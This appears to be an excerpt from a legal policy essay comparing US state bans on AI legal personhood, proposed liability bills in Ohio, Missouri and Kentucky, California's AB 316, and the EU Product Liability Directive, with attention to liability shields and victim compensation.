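At least four American states have barred legal personhood for AI systems: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the Idaho and Utah measures prevent any government entity from recognising an AI as a legal person. FastDemocracy, a legislation-tracking site, lists votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2 for the Tennessee bill.

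These laws against AI personhood had as much to do with legal rights for nature as with AI. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an essay by Tony Rost of the advocacy group The Harder Problem, reports that a state legislator responded with a bill denying personhood to a list of things that included AI, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all copied the list from Utah. Rost infers that in most of these states nobody debated AI as a separate issue.

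The sponsors of Tennessee's bill did have AI in mind. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for public office. Under the text the Tennessee General Assembly received, a "person" in the state's code includes a corporation, firm, company or association, but not artificial intelligence, an algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine.

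A definition of this kind removes duties along with rights. Many statutes begin "no person shall", and an AI system in Tennessee now falls outside all of them. This does no harm when the company using the system, itself a person, has broken the statute, but it could leave a gap if a judge thought the system alone had committed the prohibited act. Utah addressed this problem in a separate statute, passed in the same year as its ban, under which a business cannot excuse a breach of consumer protection law on the ground that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. People often mistakenly credit the ban with this effect.

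In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington, Kentucky, announced a bill to confirm both that AI is not a person and that it cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The second part addresses people who use AI to commit a crime and then blame it (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

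Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", and told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. The bill then stalled in the Senate, along with two other AI bills he had introduced. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) discusses the stalled bills alongside an executive order in which President Trump threatened to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". Maynard did not think the order covered the ban, because the ban would not have regulated how businesses use AI. For that reason, a bill that only bans AI personhood is probably safe from such a challenge, while bills that also assign liability are more exposed.

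### Who pays under the Ohio and Missouri bills

Ohio's House Bill 469, the most detailed of these, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told Route Fifty (*What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025) that courts must be able to hold that a human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". In April 2026 the bill was still in a House committee, with no recorded House vote.

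According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the legislature's own summary, the bill would make users liable for harm that an AI system causes, and the system's developers, manufacturers and parent companies liable only in certain circumstances. Much would depend on who counts as a user. If the user is the airline that installs a chatbot, Moffatt would win in Ohio too. If the user is the person typing, the bill would help companies that blame their customers, as Character Technologies did. A family who relied on a faulty home robot might be the first held liable for harm it did to a visitor.

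Its treatment of parent companies is also less strict than Claggett's remarks suggest. The text published by the Ohio Legislature protects parent companies, controlling entities and key stakeholders from veil piercing unless the claimant proves one of several listed circumstances, the first concerning subsidiaries and shell companies. A developer could not excuse itself by labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained", but it could put the system in a subsidiary, and the injured person would have to prove that the subsidiary was a means of avoiding liability.

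Missouri's bill puts more of the burden on the backers. According to the Missouri House of Representatives, any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system would be void, and if a system caused significant harm, a court could pierce the veil to reach parent companies and controlling entities. Courts have been reluctant, however, to pierce the veil merely because a company had too little money. An earlier version from 2025 also let a court treat a lack of supervision or safeguards as an owner's negligence, according to the House's summary. The 2026 bill had cleared a second House committee by early April, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

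### Rules that leave status alone

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The law does not mention personhood, but it would have ruled out Air Canada's argument in California.

The statute removes a single defence and creates no liability. Someone injured in California must still prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant may still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or point to the fault of "any other person or entity". That phrase causes no difficulty while an AI system is neither a person nor an entity. If California later made AI systems legal persons, a developer might argue that the jury should weigh its system's fault as that of an entity, which would revive the defence the legislature had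 removed. A legislature that wanted to grant AI systems legal personhood would have to amend this rule as well.

The European Union has gone further for injuries and damaged property. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect without proof of negligence, and the amount is not capped. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases against the warehouse company or online marketplace. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer also remains responsible for software updates under its control, including those that change an AI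 system after its sale.

If the delivery robot had injured the cyclist in Belgium because of faulty navigation software, the robot's maker and the software supplier would each be liable for the full damages. If the operator had instead caused the crash by skipping a safety check, the directive would not apply to the operator, and the cyclist would have to prove negligence under Belgian law. Moffatt would get nothing under the directive either, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

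The AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap by letting courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) attributes the withdrawal to limited agreement among member states and to resistance from companies worried about innovation and lawsuits. It adds that the EU, the United States and China have all preferred to regulate the people and companies behind AI systems.

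One article of the Product Liability Directive lets a member state compensate victims from a national scheme, preferably one that does not draw on public revenue, when no liable business still exists or the liable one is insolvent. This resembles the treasury that paid blood money when a killer had no kin. States do not have to offer this compensation, and a victim in a state that does not will have a right to damages but nobody to collect them from.

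| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Can an AI system be a person? | Who is liable for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah bans | In force | No | Left to other law; Utah has a separate rule against blaming AI |
| Tennessee definition | In force | No | Left to other law |
| Oklahoma bill | Stalled in the Senate | No | Left to other law |
| Ohio bill | In committee when last recorded | No | Users; developers and parents in listed circumstances |
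| Missouri bill | Through two House committees by April | No | Humans and companies in control; courts may reach parents |
| Kentucky proposal | Announced | No | Humans remain criminally responsible |
| California AB 316 | In force | Not addressed | Whoever existing law makes liable, without the autonomy defence |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies after 9 December | Not addressed | Manufacturers, then importers and others in the supply chain |

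### What a ban can and cannot prevent

The Uttarakhand High Court recognised the Ganges as a legal person even though the river had no money or workable guardian. Utah's ban prevents a judge from doing the same for a chatbot. In states with such bans, only a legislature can make AI systems legal persons. That is an advantage, although the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law for taking such decisions away from the courts.

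Rost objects that the laws close the question permanently. None has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science, and Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. "Permanently" is too strong, since a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, but someone would have to spend time on the repeal. Supporters of a ban would give up very little by accepting the ten-year limit Rost suggests. The objection applies more to Ohio, which would declare machines incapable of consciousness, than to Tennessee, which only edited a definition. A legislature can decide who is liable for a car crash without knowing whether the car is conscious.

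The bans do much less to prevent the liability shield that their sponsors fear. Suppose the maker of the delivery robot operates in Tennessee. The robot cannot be a person there, but the maker can form a company called Robot 17 LLC, give it the robot and the equivalent of £20,000, and let it run the deliveries. The cyclist with £300,000 of injuries would then face the same problem that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned of, a defendant without enough money to pay. Every state accepts the company's registration, and Tennessee's definition confirms that the company is a person. Whether the cyclist can recover from the maker depends on product liability and veil piercing, which the ban does not change.

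They could in principle also block something useful. A fund for accident victims that belonged to the AI system itself, as land belongs to an idol, would be impossible in all four states. The loss is small, because a trust could serve the same purpose. According to BillTrack50's summary, Oklahoma's bill would have protected corporations, associations and other legal entities that the law recognised before November 2026, so a company holding such a fund should have been protected too.

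Ohio's version carries more risk. The essay *ohio house bill 469* quotes the bill's definition of AI, which covers any software that simulates human cognitive functions and produces outputs by "rules-based logic". Read literally, that could include a simple program that releases money when a court files a judgment. If such a program could not hold a leadership position in a business, a lawyer might advise against letting it control a compensation fund, even under human trustees. Automatic payment is one of the few things software could do better for victims than a mutawalli or a shebait did, because a program that pays on judgment cannot be persuaded to delay. An exception for funds held by a human or corporate trustee would remove the doubt.
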